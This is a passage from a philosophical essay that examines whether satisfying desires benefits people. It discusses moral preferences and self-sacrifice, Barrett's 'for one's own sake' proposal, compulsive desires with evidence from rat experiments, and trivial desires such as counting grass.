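Sobel (2017) makes a simpler objection to judgement subjectivism in *How to be a Subjectivist*. He finds it plausible that chocolate ice cream is better for him than vanilla because he likes it better, but much less plausible that it is better for him because he believes it is. Beliefs can be true or false, so they ought to match the facts. Believing that a train leaves at noon doesn't make it leave then. Liking and wanting aren't true or false in this way, which makes it easier to see how they could create value.

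This is why Sobel thinks subjectivists should begin with matters of taste. He defends a *Minimal Resonance Constraint*, which says that when we choose something simply because it pleases us, as with music or pyjamas, it benefits us only if we like or favour it in some way. This is weaker than Railton's claim, which covers everything that is good for a person, so it is harder to reject. Sobel acknowledges that a subjectivist still has to deal with the man who counts blades of grass, and with morality, which seems to bind people whatever they want.

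According to Wall and Sobel's *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (2025), a theory is subjective because of the role it gives to "warrantless attitudes" in grounding welfare. A liking for chocolate is one example, since nothing about chocolate makes it the correct flavour to like. Evaluatively loaded preferences fall outside this category. The novelist, for instance, thinks that a great novel deserves years of her life, and if she became convinced that it didn't, she would probably stop wanting to write one.

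A desire theorist can easily accommodate that change of mind, because once the writer stops wanting to write the novel, the account no longer counts writing it as good for her. The case is harder if she is wrong about the novel's worth and never finds out. She still wants to write it, and if she finishes it as planned, an account that counts actual desires implies that she benefits as much as if she had been right.

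## Is it good for a person to get what she wants on moral grounds?

The novelist wants to write a great novel as part of her own life, so she plausibly gains by writing it. Moral preferences are harder for preference-satisfaction accounts to handle, because a person can be right about what she ought to do, want to do it, succeed in doing it, and be worse off as a result.

Adams described what he called the problem of idealistic desires in a passage from *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) that Heathwood quotes. Someone who cares about other people may give up her own good for theirs, so what she prefers on the whole, even with full knowledge, may not be what is best for her. Adams thought that someone who loves truthfulness or human dignity may likewise tell the truth, or refuse to abase herself, "at great cost to herself and for nobody else's benefit".

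### Can anyone sacrifice herself?

In 1980 Mark Overvold argued that the usual desire accounts make self-sacrifice impossible. A person sacrifices herself only if she acts voluntarily, knows what she is doing, and ends up worse off than if she had done something else. But if she acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants. If she is also well informed, these accounts imply that what she most wants is best for her, so she hasn't sacrificed anything. Richard Brandt, who had defended a desire account, accepted the argument and concluded that satisfying some desires must add nothing to a person's welfare.

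Heathwood illustrates the problem with a case he calls *Trolley Variation*. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill you instead. You reflect that each of the five matters as much as you do, and you reluctantly pull the lever. You get the outcome you most want, but it would be absurd to conclude that being killed is best for you.

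A summative account doesn't have this consequence, as Heathwood argues in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011). Only the totals matter on such an account, so your present ranking of your possible lives gets no special weight. Suppose your wish to save the five has a strength of 100, and the rest of your life would otherwise contain 1,000 more units of satisfaction than of frustration. If you pull the lever, you get 100 at most. If you don't, you get 1,000 − 100 = 900. You would be much better off not pulling the lever, so pulling it is a sacrifice.

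Someone might object that a person who vividly understood these totals would always prefer the life with the higher total. Heathwood replies with a case in which an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she will live in decadence and come to want nothing else, while everyone else is miserable. In the other, she will toil and hate it, while everyone else flourishes. She knows that the decadent life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the life of toil. A person can therefore be fully informed about what she would want in each life without caring whether she gets it.

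A global account can't use this reply as easily, because you prefer the shorter life in which you save the five. Heathwood adds that people change their minds about whole lives. A woman may prefer a soldier's life when she is twenty and regret it when she is sixty. If her current preference determines how good that life is for her overall, the same life is good at one time and bad at another, which makes little sense. So global accounts do worse when a person has a moral reason for preferring a life, although Parfit found them more plausible in his example of the very long life.

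### The last slice of pizza

The summative reply works for the trolley because you die and miss all the satisfactions you would otherwise have had. In Heathwood's *Pig Slice*, the fuller version of the pizza example, you do not die, and this time you are the one who pretends to be full. Your craving lasts all evening, but you still think you did the right thing and never wish you had chosen differently. The pizza would not have harmed your health.

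Suppose you crave a slice but give it to your friend. You will satisfy your preferences for walks, films and books either way, so those satisfactions cancel out. Suppose also that your craving has a strength of 5 and your preference that your friend have the slice, which must be stronger because you acted on it, has a strength of 7. Giving the slice away scores 7 − 5 = 2. If your desires would have been the same after eating it, eating it scores 5 − 7 = −2. The account therefore implies that you did better by going without, although it seems obvious that you gave something up for your friend.

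Heathwood had earlier discussed a similar case, in which Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends but spends Friday night at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. He points out that the disco's value for her depends on the desires she would have had once she was there. On the dance floor, she would have wanted to hear the song that was playing and to dance with the person in front of her, and her wish to be at the soup kitchen might have faded. In that case the disco would have been better for her, and she made a sacrifice. If she would instead have spent the whole night wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is less clear that she lost anything by going there.

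This reply can also help with the pizza, because eating the slice would satisfy desires for its taste that you have while eating but not while watching your friend eat. But whether eating it is better for you then depends on whether those desires outweigh your moral preference. If choices measure a preference's strength, a moral preference can be very strong without involving much feeling. You might give up ten slices before changing your mind, and still feel nothing in particular about your friend getting them. It is hard to believe that giving the slice away benefits you greatly because it satisfies a preference you feel so little about. Heathwood himself came to think that the problem needed a further answer, and proposed counting only desires for things that genuinely attract a person.

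He doesn't claim that every generous act is a sacrifice. If guilt would have kept you from enjoying the pizza, giving it away may have been best for you, and you can still deserve praise for it.

### Sympathy and commitment

Whether a person gains by helping others can depend on why she helps them. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguished *sympathy*, in which other people's condition affects one's own welfare, from *commitment*. His example of sympathy is a person who feels sick from knowing that others are being tortured. In the simplest kind of commitment, a person chooses an option that she believes will leave her worse off than another would.

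Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, explains how sympathy and commitment differ as motives. An action is based on sympathy, in Sen's technical sense, if it benefits both someone else and the person who acts, and would not have happened without the prospect of the benefit to the person who acts. Suppose that Omar and Ruth each give £50 to famine relief. Omar acts from sympathy, because he gives only because pictures of the famine distress him and he will feel better if he helps. Ruth acts from commitment, because she gives because she thinks she should. She may feel better afterwards too, but she would have given the money even if she had expected to feel nothing.

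As Peacock points out, commitment doesn't determine how giving affects the giver's welfare. Ruth's gift may make her worse off, make no difference to her, or be the best thing she could have done for herself. So we can't infer that giving was good for her from her choice to give or from how much she gave. Sen thought commitment broke the link economists had assumed between what people choose and what is best for them.

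A desire theorist could reply that desires matter rather than choices, and that Ruth benefits because she *wants* people to have food and they get it. Scanlon has an example that makes this hard to accept. Suppose he greatly admires a woman with whom he has no connection, and wants her struggles and sacrifices to end in success and happiness. Counting only informed preferences won't exclude this desire, since learning more about her might strengthen it. But he thinks her success would make no difference to the quality of his own life. If he heard the news, he might be delighted, and the delight would be good for him. That would be a case of sympathy, however, and a preference-satisfaction account implies that he benefits even if he never hears.

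Scanlon adds that someone's life may be especially admirable because he sacrificed his own good for others, but only if he gave something up. A man who abandons an ambition to help his family may lose accomplishments that would have made his life better for him, even if he is happier and less stressed as a result. If getting what he most wanted, in this case to help his family, were automatically best for him, we couldn't describe what he gave up.

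### Dividing a cake

Moral preferences also cause trouble when we use preferences to compare benefits to different people. Heathwood quotes a 1987 example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in which Desdemona and Iago have a cake to divide. They are about the same size, have similar appetites and enjoy cake equally. Iago is selfish and would take all of it, while Desdemona is altruistic and would divide it equally.

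Suppose that eating no cake satisfies Iago's appetite to degree 0, half the cake to degree 6, and the whole cake to degree 10, and that the same is true of Desdemona. The second half adds less than the first because they are getting full. Iago ranks the outcomes by his own appetite alone, and Desdemona ranks them by the sum of both appetites. The last column of the table rescales each person's ranking so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1.

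| Who gets the cake | Total appetite satisfied | Iago's ranking | Desdemona's ranking | Total preference satisfaction | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Iago | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Half each | 12 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 1.6 |
| All to Desdemona | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Total appetite favours the equal split, by 12 to 10. But total preference satisfaction favours giving Iago everything, by 20 to 18. This happens because Desdemona's ranking includes Iago's appetite, which his own ranking has already counted. If *i* and *d* are the degrees to which Iago's and Desdemona's appetites are satisfied, the total is

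*i* + (*i* + *d*) = 2*i* + *d*

so his appetite counts twice and hers counts once. If Iago were altruistic too, both appetites would count twice and the split would win by 24 to 20. Desdemona's generosity reduces her share only because Iago doesn't return it.

Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 changes the result. Iago's scores of 10, 6 and 0 become 1, 0.6 and 0. Desdemona's run only from 10 to 12, so they become 0 for either unequal outcome and 1 for the split. The split now wins by 1.6 to 1. We have changed only how we compare the two people's scales, not the people or their rankings. The 20 to 18 result shows how double counting can distort a total, but it doesn't show that every way of adding preferences would favour Iago.

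It is unclear which comparison is correct. According to Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Harsanyi supposed that an observer could rank possible lives by imagining herself in each person's place. But an observer who imagined being Desdemona would still have to decide whether Desdemona's welfare depends partly on her moral views or only on her enjoyment of the cake. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the philosopher Daniel Hausman's argument that imagining oneself in other people's places can't tell us whose preferences are better satisfied. If we know only how each person ranks her options, we can at most match people's top options with each other and their bottom options with each other, and we can't compare the options in between.

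Matching the tops and bottoms of their rankings would be enough to favour the equal split in this case. Moving from giving Iago the whole cake to dividing it equally takes Desdemona from the bottom of her ranking to the top, while Iago falls only part of the way down his. But someone who thinks that Desdemona cares only slightly about the split, and Iago enormously about the cake, would deny that their scales have equal lengths.

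Suppose instead that the cake can't be cut, so one of them must have all of it. Iago wants it for himself. Desdemona ranks the two outcomes equally, because the total appetite satisfied is 10 either way. If her ranking measures her welfare, she is exactly as well off going hungry as eating the whole cake. But she is as hungry as Iago and would enjoy it just as much. No rescaling can fix this error in measurement, which concerns her welfare alone and which we can see without comparing her with anyone. Economists face a similar difficulty when people report in surveys what they would pay, on moral grounds, to protect a forest they will never visit.

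### Leaving moral preferences out

The obvious remedy is to exclude moral preferences from the account of welfare. This requires a rule for identifying them, which might be based on what a preference is about or where it comes from.

Sidgwick restricted desires by their content when he limited his discussion to what a person desires for himself and not benevolently for others. Ronald Dworkin also proposed counting only self-regarding preferences. Overvold's version is the most precise. As Barrett (2025) explains in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, it counts a desire only if, as a matter of logic, what the person wants can occur only while she exists. My desire to visit Rome passes this test, because I can't visit Rome unless I exist, but Scanlon's desire for the success of the woman he admires doesn't.

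Heathwood objects that such restrictions exclude too much. If a devoted fan wants above all for his team to win tonight, and it wins, surely something has gone well for him. But his desire is about the team, which could win without him. Hedonists would count the fan's pleasure even though it is pleasure in somebody else's victory, so it would be odd for desire theorists not to count his desire.

Overvold's test also excludes too little. As Barrett notes, following the philosopher David Velleman, a person must exist to do her duty, so her desire to do it passes the test however bad doing it is for her. Your desire in *Pig Slice* also passes if you want *to give* your friend the slice. The test therefore excludes the fan's desire, which seemed relevant to his welfare, and includes the moral desire that caused the problem.

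A rule based on origin would exclude preferences that arise from a person's moral views or altruism. Brandt suggested leaving out altruistic desires, and the philosopher Harriet Baber excludes preferences that people have in response to feelings of moral obligation, though Heathwood notes that she denies these are preferences at all. On her view, giving away the slice doesn't show that you preferred to give it away. Baber admits that moral motives may be difficult to separate from others.

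Even a perfect method of sorting these preferences would leave a problem. Suppose a sports fan has supported his team through ten terrible seasons because he thinks loyalty is a virtue. His desire for the team to win now comes partly from an ideal, but a victory doesn't matter any less to him for that reason. If anything, it matters more. Similarly, a woman may become a public defender because she believes everyone deserves a fair trial, and come to care deeply about her clients. Winning their cases seems to be a large part of what makes her life go well. Heathwood makes the general point that if we truly care about certain values or people, it can be worse for *us* when things go badly for them.

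Harsanyi proposed a further restriction that excludes antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. This wouldn't help with self-sacrifice, since Desdemona's preference is not antisocial. Heathwood finds it unclear whether Harsanyi meant to exclude antisocial preferences from a person's own welfare or only from the social total.

### Wanting something for one's own sake

Barrett agrees that a desire theorist should count only some desires. He proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it *for her own sake*, regardless of the desire's content or origin.

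Philosophers usually describe a desire by saying who has it, what she wants and how strongly she wants it. Barrett adds the desire's *target*, the person for whose sake she wants it. Imagine a father who wants his daughter to win an award. She might accuse him of wanting this for his own sake and not for hers. Whether or not she is right, the same man wants the same thing, perhaps equally strongly, so the difference must be in the target. A desire can also have several targets, as when someone wants a joint project to succeed partly for her own sake and partly for her colleague's. Other desires, such as a wish for beauty in the world, may have no target at all.

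Barrett argues that targets can differ even when a person wants something for itself, so the difference need not come from the father wanting the award as a means to different goals, such as feeling proud himself or making his daughter happy. If a friend's child is in danger, you may want the child to be safe for the child's sake, for your friend's sake, or for nobody's sake in particular, without wanting the child's safety as a means to anything else.

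This proposal gives plausible results in many of the cases above. Scanlon presumably wants the woman he admires to succeed for her sake, so her success doesn't benefit him. In *Pig Slice* you want your friend to have the slice for your friend's sake, but you want to eat it for your own sake, so you lose by giving it away. But a parent can benefit when things go well for her child, because parents usually want this for their own sake as well as the child's. Barrett's example is a parent who asks a child to wear a helmet "for me".

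The fan is a harder case for Barrett. If asked for whose sake he wanted the team to win, the fan might well say the club's or the city's. If that is the whole truth, Barrett's proposal excludes his desire, just as Overvold's did. Barrett could answer that a fan who cares so much must want the win at least partly for his own sake. That may be true, but then we seem to be using our view of whether the fan benefits to identify the target of his desire, when we were supposed to use the target to decide whether he benefits.

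Barrett also considers a woman who meets a sick stranger on a train and wants, for *her own* sake, the stranger to recover. His account implies that she benefits from the recovery. He thinks this is plausible if we add that she felt a deep connection with the stranger. Without some explanation like this, her desire seems pointless, like wanting to have exactly 92 friends. He treats pointless desires as a separate problem for desire theories.

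#### Is the proposal ad hoc or circular?

A critic might suspect that Barrett invented targets to rescue the theory. Barrett answers that we need them to describe the father and the award, whatever we think about welfare. This seems a good answer, because the daughter's accusation makes sense even to people who have never heard of a desire theory.

The charge of circularity is more serious. If wanting something for my own sake just means having a desire whose satisfaction would be good for me, the proposal explains welfare by appeal to welfare. Barrett replies that a desire's target is a psychological fact about it and doesn't depend on whether anyone benefits. For example, I can want something for your sake even if it is no good for you.

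A more careful critic could say that to want something for a person's sake is to want it while *thinking* of it as good for her. Barrett argues that this wouldn't make his account strictly circular, because the account would mention only people's thoughts about welfare. He compares it to the view that an act is wrong if most people believe it is wrong, which has many faults but isn't circular in the relevant way. But he admits that combining his theory with the critic's definition might still seem to leave something unexplained. It would make his theory a close relative of judgement subjectivism, and a person trying to work out what was good for her would face the same difficulty Leila did with her cello.

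So Barrett relies mainly on a different reply, that we can want something for a person's sake without thinking it would increase her welfare. A parent might tell her adult son that his life of villainy is going very well for him, but that she wants him to be virtuous, for his sake, even if that makes him worse off. Barrett thinks she could say this sincerely and intelligibly. He grants that she must think virtue would be good for her son in some broad sense, but not that she must think it would promote his welfare.

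This reply is convincing, but it raises a problem. Suppose the son comes to agree with his mother. He now wants to be virtuous for his own sake, and he also expects to be worse off for it. On Barrett's account, becoming virtuous benefits him in proportion to how much he wants it. If he wants it more than all the pleasures he is giving up, he will be better off on balance, and he is mistaken to think he is making a sacrifice. Yet Barrett relied on our finding it intelligible when the mother said that virtue might make her son worse off.

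Barrett accepts that if someone wants to be morally upright for her own sake, she benefits from becoming so, much as she would from succeeding in any other personal project. That is plausible when she gives up little for the project. It is less plausible in Adams's example of the person who refuses to abase herself. She doesn't refuse for anyone else's benefit, and if asked for whose sake she refused, she might naturally say her own, because she couldn't have respected herself otherwise. If her desire is strong enough, his proposal implies that refusing was best for her, however much she lost by it. Barrett could say that she wants to keep her dignity for nobody's sake in particular, but he would need a reason to think so besides its giving the right answer.

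## Does satisfying a compulsive desire benefit the person who has it?

A woman who refuses to abase herself can say what she finds good about refusing, but people with compulsive desires often see nothing good in what they feel driven to do. A simple preference-satisfaction account still implies that they benefit from satisfying those desires.

### Parfit's addict

Parfit asks you to suppose that you accept a summative account and that he offers to make your life go better. He injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire itself is neither pleasant nor painful. It would become very painful if you left it unsatisfied for an hour, but he gives you ample supplies, so this never happens. The injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful either, and you otherwise spend your days as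 you do now.

These stipulations rule out the usual reasons a drug is good or bad for someone, since you get no pleasure from it and it doesn't make you ill. A summative theorist therefore can't treat you like the thirsty man at the polluted river, whose drink frustrated many of his other desires.

Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 8. You always satisfy it, so it adds 8 × 365 = 2,920 to your total each year. You would also like to be cured, but Parfit expects this wish to be weaker than the craving, because the addiction causes you little trouble beyond having to carry supplies. If the wish has a strength of 3 and we count it as frustrated every day, it subtracts 1,095, so the addiction leaves you 1,825 better off each year. You still gain if we treat the craving as one long desire and count both it and the wish for a cure only once, since 8 − 3 = 5.

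Parfit finds it implausible that he has benefited you at all, and he thinks people who aren't hedonists can agree. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the case is possible. You are supposed to feel no pleasure, even though you strongly want the injection, know you are getting it, and still want it as you get it. But on the view of pleasure that Parfit uses in the essay that presents the case, an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it at the time. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, Parfit has done something like introducing you to a food that you come to crave and can eat every day. Heathwood also thinks the word "addiction" biases us, because psychologists reserve it for conditions that cause distress or harm.

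The point about bias seems fair, but the case still looks possible. A man who checks his front door three times wants it to be locked and knows that it is, but he may get no pleasure from knowing it. Heathwood himself thinks the link between desire and pleasure holds for only one sense of "desire". In the behavioural sense, to desire something is just to be disposed to try to bring it about, so you could want the injection without enjoying it.

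### Radio Man

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a purer case, which Heathwood quotes. A man is in "a strange functional state" that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He isn't trying to hear music or the news. Quinn could not see how this state in itself gave the man even a weak reason to turn on radios, even when he would lose nothing by doing so.

Quinn was attacking the view that desires give us reasons to act. Heathwood explains how to turn the example against desire theories of welfare:

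1. If turning on radios benefited Radio Man, he would have some reason to do it.
2. He has no reason to do it.
3. So turning on radios doesn't benefit him.

The first premise is plausible, since people seem to have some reason to do whatever is good for them. But the second goes further than Quinn's remark that the state *in itself* gives no reason. A desire theorist could agree with Quinn and say that the reason comes from the benefit, as it did for the father who bought his daughter a telescope. To rule this out, a critic has to claim that Radio Man has no reason at all, which is hard to establish without first deciding whether he benefits.

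Suppose a friend takes Radio Man to a warehouse with two hundred silent radios and lets him turn them all on. If he feels no enthusiasm before, during or after, it is hard to believe that the friend has benefited him.

### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit's remedy is to count only global preferences, such as your preference not to become an addict or, once addicted, to be cured. The morning cravings don't count, because you already considered them when you formed your preference about the addiction as a whole. On this account, the addiction is therefore bad for you. Radio Man's urge to turn on the radio in front of him doesn't count either.

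Heathwood finds it unclear which preferences are global. Parfit's definition includes preferences about a part of one's life "considered as a whole", but one could consider this morning's injection as a whole, and the craving for it would then count as global. Dropping the clause about parts of a life would exclude too much, because wanting to become a philosopher is about as large a desire as people have, yet it isn't about one's whole life.

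Even with a clear definition, we would need to know why a weak global preference should override strong daily desires. Heathwood imagines someone whose severe religious upbringing has left him with a preference against certain innocent pleasures, which he regularly enjoys anyway. Ideally he would lose the aversion, but if he can't, he seems better off enjoying the pleasures despite the frustrated preference. Yet, like Parfit's addict, he has a global preference that opposes stronger daily desires. If we think this man benefits and the addict doesn't, the likely explanation is that this man enjoys himself, and enjoyment plays no part in a global account.

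Global accounts also bring back the problem of self-sacrifice, because you prefer the life in which you divert the trolley onto yourself. Adding up satisfactions gives the right answer about the trolley and the wrong one about the drug, and counting global preferences does the reverse. To avoid both errors, Heathwood counts only desires whose objects genuinely attract the person.

Parfit also argued for global accounts from his preference for fifty superb years over an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living. Heathwood replies by imagining a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95 per cent as good at every moment. If the first life has 50 years worth 100 units each, its total is 5,000, and the second has 100 years worth 95 units each, for a total of 9,500. Most people would prefer the second life to the first, and presumably the third to the second for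 the same reason, and so on. After ninety steps, each year is worth only about one unit. Someone who prefers each life to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, has circular preferences. A global account that accepts these preferences implies that the last life is both better and worse for him than the first. One that requires him to make them consistent may no longer support Parfit's verdict.

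### Wanting to want

Another remedy is to count only what a person wants herself to want. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but also wants to refrain from taking it. The addict also has a *second-order* desire, a desire about his own desires. He wants the wish to refrain, not the craving, to determine what he does. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but others have used the idea in theories of welfare, and Heathwood lists Railton among them. In Railton's version, a person's good is roughly what she would want her actual self to want or pursue if she were fully informed.

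Parfit considered a simpler rule, under which we ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. He rejected it because it implies that great pain can't be bad for the person who feels it. A woman in agony intensely wants not to be in that state. She would also prefer not to have this desire, because her state would not be painful if she didn't dislike it. Under the rule, we would therefore ignore her desire to be out of pain.

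Frankfurt's example suggests a better rule. The woman would rather not need relief, but given that she is in pain, she is willing to act on her desire for it. The unwilling addict doesn't want to act on his craving even while he has it. So a theorist could count only the desires that a person wants to act on, given that she has them. This rule counts the woman's desire for relief and excludes the addict's desire for the drug.

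However, as Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975, if second-order desires are simply more desires, it is unclear why they should have special authority. The man with the religious upbringing may not want to act on his desire for innocent pleasures, but that doesn't seem to make those pleasures worthless to him. The natural answer is that a second-order desire matters when it expresses a judgement about which desires are worth acting on. But then the theorist excludes the craving because the addict thinks badly of it, which puts an evaluation back into the account.

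If the addict judges that the drug is bad for him, the second-order account comes close to judgement subjectivism and faces the problem Leila had in working out whether the cello was good for her. If his judgement is a moral one, the account again has trouble with self-sacrifice. Suppose you are ashamed of craving the last slice of pizza and don't want to act on the craving, so you leave the slice to your friend. The account implies that eating it would have done you no good, and therefore that you gave up nothing.

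### Animals and small children

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) remarks that, like his cat, he often simply does what he wants to do. A cat may want to lie in the sun, and a hungry baby wants milk, but neither is likely to have a preference about its life as a whole or about which of its desires should move it. Frankfurt thought that animals and very young children lack second-order desires of the kind he had in mind. If only higher-order or global preferences count toward welfare, then nothing, including pain, is good or bad for a cat or a baby.

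A theorist could apply the summative account to these creatures and the restricted account to everyone else. Lin's objection to Dorsey about the baby who grows up would then apply. On this proposal, a girl who loves splashing in puddles stops benefiting from it once she can reflect on her desires, unless she also wants to want it. Some adults may also live one day at a time, with no preferences about their lives as a whole, and it would be strange if nothing could benefit them.

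Alternatively, we could count every desire that its owner doesn't reject. This would include the baby's milk and the girl's puddles. But it would also include Radio Man's radios, if he has never formed an opinion about his habit. And since animals such as cats and rats can't reject their desires, this rule could never exclude their compulsions.

### Wanting without liking

Experimenters have produced something close to a compulsion in rats, in work that grew out of a theory of addiction that the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge 2024) distinguishes "wanting" a reward from liking it, which is the pleasure of getting it. The quotation marks indicate a motivational pull that can occur without any conscious desire, often triggered by a cue such as the sight of a syringe. Robinson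 and Berridge argue that "wanting" depends on the brain's dopamine systems and liking does not. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes these systems lastingly more reactive to drug cues, so "wanting" grows even if liking stays the same.

Researchers can measure liking in animals by watching their faces. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats react similarly. In early experiments, Berridge and others destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in reward-related parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating, drinking and pursuing rewards, but they still showed the normal facial signs of liking when the experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths.

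Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, produced the opposite combination. They placed rats in a chamber with a metal rod that gave an electric shock when touched. In one group, they had made cells in the central amygdala, a region that affects motivation, sensitive to light. Whenever a rat in this group came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser activated the cells. Control rats received the same laser light, but their cells didn't respond to it, and they touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away. The stimulated rats touched it five times on average on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They startled and pulled back at each shock, as the control rats did, but then returned. They also climbed over a barrier to reach the rod.

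Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, found that activating only the cells with one type of dopamine receptor, D1, was enough to produce this behaviour. Over three days, rats whose D1 cells were activated took about 14 shocks a session, while control rats took fewer than two. On the fourth day the experimenters left the laser off, and the same rats took about two shocks. When the experimenters turned it back on the next day, the number rose to between 11 and 12.

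Some evidence suggests that the rats weren't just putting up with the shocks to get a laser they enjoyed. When Nguyen and Berridge let the rats turn on the laser by itself, about 60 per cent of the D1 group did so. The four D1 rats that didn't had still taken about 14 shocks a session from the rod, compared with 17 for the rats that worked for the laser. With only four rats in one group, this comparison is weak on its own. But Warlow and colleagues had also found that the laser didn't attract rats to a wooden block or to a rod without electricity, which would be surprising if the laser itself were the reward.

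### From rats to addicts

The human evidence is less extreme. In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge describe, people who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Up to 45 per cent of Parkinson's patients who take certain dopamine-stimulating drugs may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble or shop compulsively. Some patients also crave extra doses of their medication, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. Robinson and Berridge think a person may be able to "want" a drug she doesn't like at all, but only in a few extreme cases.

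In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said that both were placebos and often insisted that they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. These users were even further from ordinary wanting than Parfit's addict, because he knows what he wants.

Researchers disagree about how widely the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction applies. Critics argue that dopamine matters much less in opioid addiction than in cocaine addiction, citing two brain-scanning studies in which opioids produced no dopamine release in dependent users. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that these users had taken methadone only a day earlier, which could have hidden the effect, and that two other studies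 did find a release. They admit that the human evidence is scant, and stress that many people take drugs for other reasons, such as fitting in or relieving distress, and never develop compulsive urges. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) calls the theory useful but incomplete because it mostly leaves out the processes that should restrain motivation.

Robinson and Berridge think addicts can often resist their desires. Addicts respond to incentives and show considerable ingenuity in getting money for drugs, so they aren't helpless in the way that a man carried off by the wind is, which was Aristotle's example of compulsion. On this view, a compulsion distorts choice rather than bypassing it. If that is right, economists can't identify compulsive desires just by looking for behaviour that seems mechanical. The strength of a desire also can't be what makes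 its satisfaction worthless. Robinson and Berridge compare addiction to starvation, which can make food nearly irresistible, and a starving person plainly benefits from a meal.

The experiments make Parfit's stipulations easier to believe, since they suggest that strong motivation doesn't require pleasure. But unlike his addict, who still wants the injection while he is getting it, the rats may have stopped wanting contact with the rod as soon as they had it, since they pulled away at each shock. If so, Heathwood's requirement that a desire persist while its object is present would exclude the rats' desires but not the addict's.

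Experiments in which rats touch a rod that shocks them can't settle whether satisfying a desire is a benefit. A theorist could accept all of the findings and still say that each touch does the rat some good, which the pain outweighs. Most of us would reject this, but we would do so because of our views about what is good for an animal, which the experiments don't test.

Satisfying a desire can also benefit someone who does not like what she gets. Parfit mentions that near the end of his life Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Freud's last months plausibly went better for him because he got what he preferred, although he suffered more. Unlike the addict, he saw something worth having in what he chose. But a preference theorist who uses this difference to explain why only Freud benefited is relying on Freud's value judgement.

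## Does satisfying a trivial desire benefit the person who has it?

Unlike Parfit's addict, who sees nothing good in his injections, a person with a trivial desire may see a great deal of good in what she wants, even though it looks pointless to everyone else. The standard example is Rawls's man who counts blades of grass. Critics of preference-satisfaction accounts often assume that the counting does him no good, but Rawls thought it did.

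Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, returns to the original passage in *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls had proposed an "Aristotelian Principle" of human motivation, which says that, other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities become more developed or complex. This is why people generally prefer chess to draughts. The grass-counter is an exception. He is clever enough to solve difficult mathematical problems for a fee, but he enjoys only counting grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls said we would be surprised to meet such a man, and would first look for another explanation, such as neurosis. But if this really is his nature, then "the good for this man is indeed counting blades of grass". Rawls defined a person's good by the rational plan of life he would choose, and wanted to show that this definition holds even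 if the Aristotelian Principle fails.

### What the examples could refute

Elizabeth Anscombe used the example of a saucer of mud to ask whether a person can want just anything, which is not a question about welfare either. If someone says he wants a saucer of mud for no further purpose, we can hardly understand him until he says what is desirable about it.

Richard Kraut and David Brink use examples of trivial desires to criticize desire theories of welfare. Kraut describes a man whose project is to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. Kraut can't see why this is worth the man's while, and complains that desire theories are "too accepting of desires as they stand". Brink describes a person devoted to collecting lint, and objects that these theories put no limits on what a desire may be for.

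Such cases could refute either of two claims:

- *Sufficiency.* Whenever a person gets something she wants, she benefits.
- *Presumption.* If a person wants something, we should presume that getting it would be good for her, unless something defeats the presumption.

A single satisfied desire that didn't benefit the person who had it would refute Sufficiency. Presumption is harder to refute because it allows exceptions. To reject Presumption, a critic has to claim that wanting lint gives us no reason at all to think that lint would be good for the collector. Bruckner, who gives up Sufficiency but defends Presumption, takes Kraut and Brink to be making this stronger claim.

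When people call a desire trivial, they sometimes mean only that it is unusual. A woman who collects airline sick bags may be delighted with each new one, and the rarity of her hobby is no reason to doubt that it does her good. At other times they mean that the desire crowds out better things. Suppose a man satisfies a desire of strength 5 each day by counting grass in parks. If he spent less time there, he would come to want friends and music with a combined strength of 12, and would get them. A summative account implies that he would be better off with the friends and music, but not that counting is worth nothing to him.

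Or they may mean that the person herself sees nothing good in what she wants, as when someone always ties her left shoe before her right. Bruckner thinks these are the only cases in which she gains nothing from getting what she wants.

### Being able to say what one sees in it

According to Bruckner, satisfying a desire benefits its owner if and only if she could describe its object in a way that lets other people understand what she sees in it. Following Anscombe, he calls such a description a *desirability characterization*. We can apply the condition in four steps:

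1. Ask the person what is good about the thing she wants, or imagine asking her. She need not have thought about it before. Bruckner had never reflected on his desire to wear a coat on a cold day, but he could easily explain it.
2. Check that she describes the thing and not the cause of her desire. "I was brought up that way" tells us how she came to want it, but not what she sees in it.
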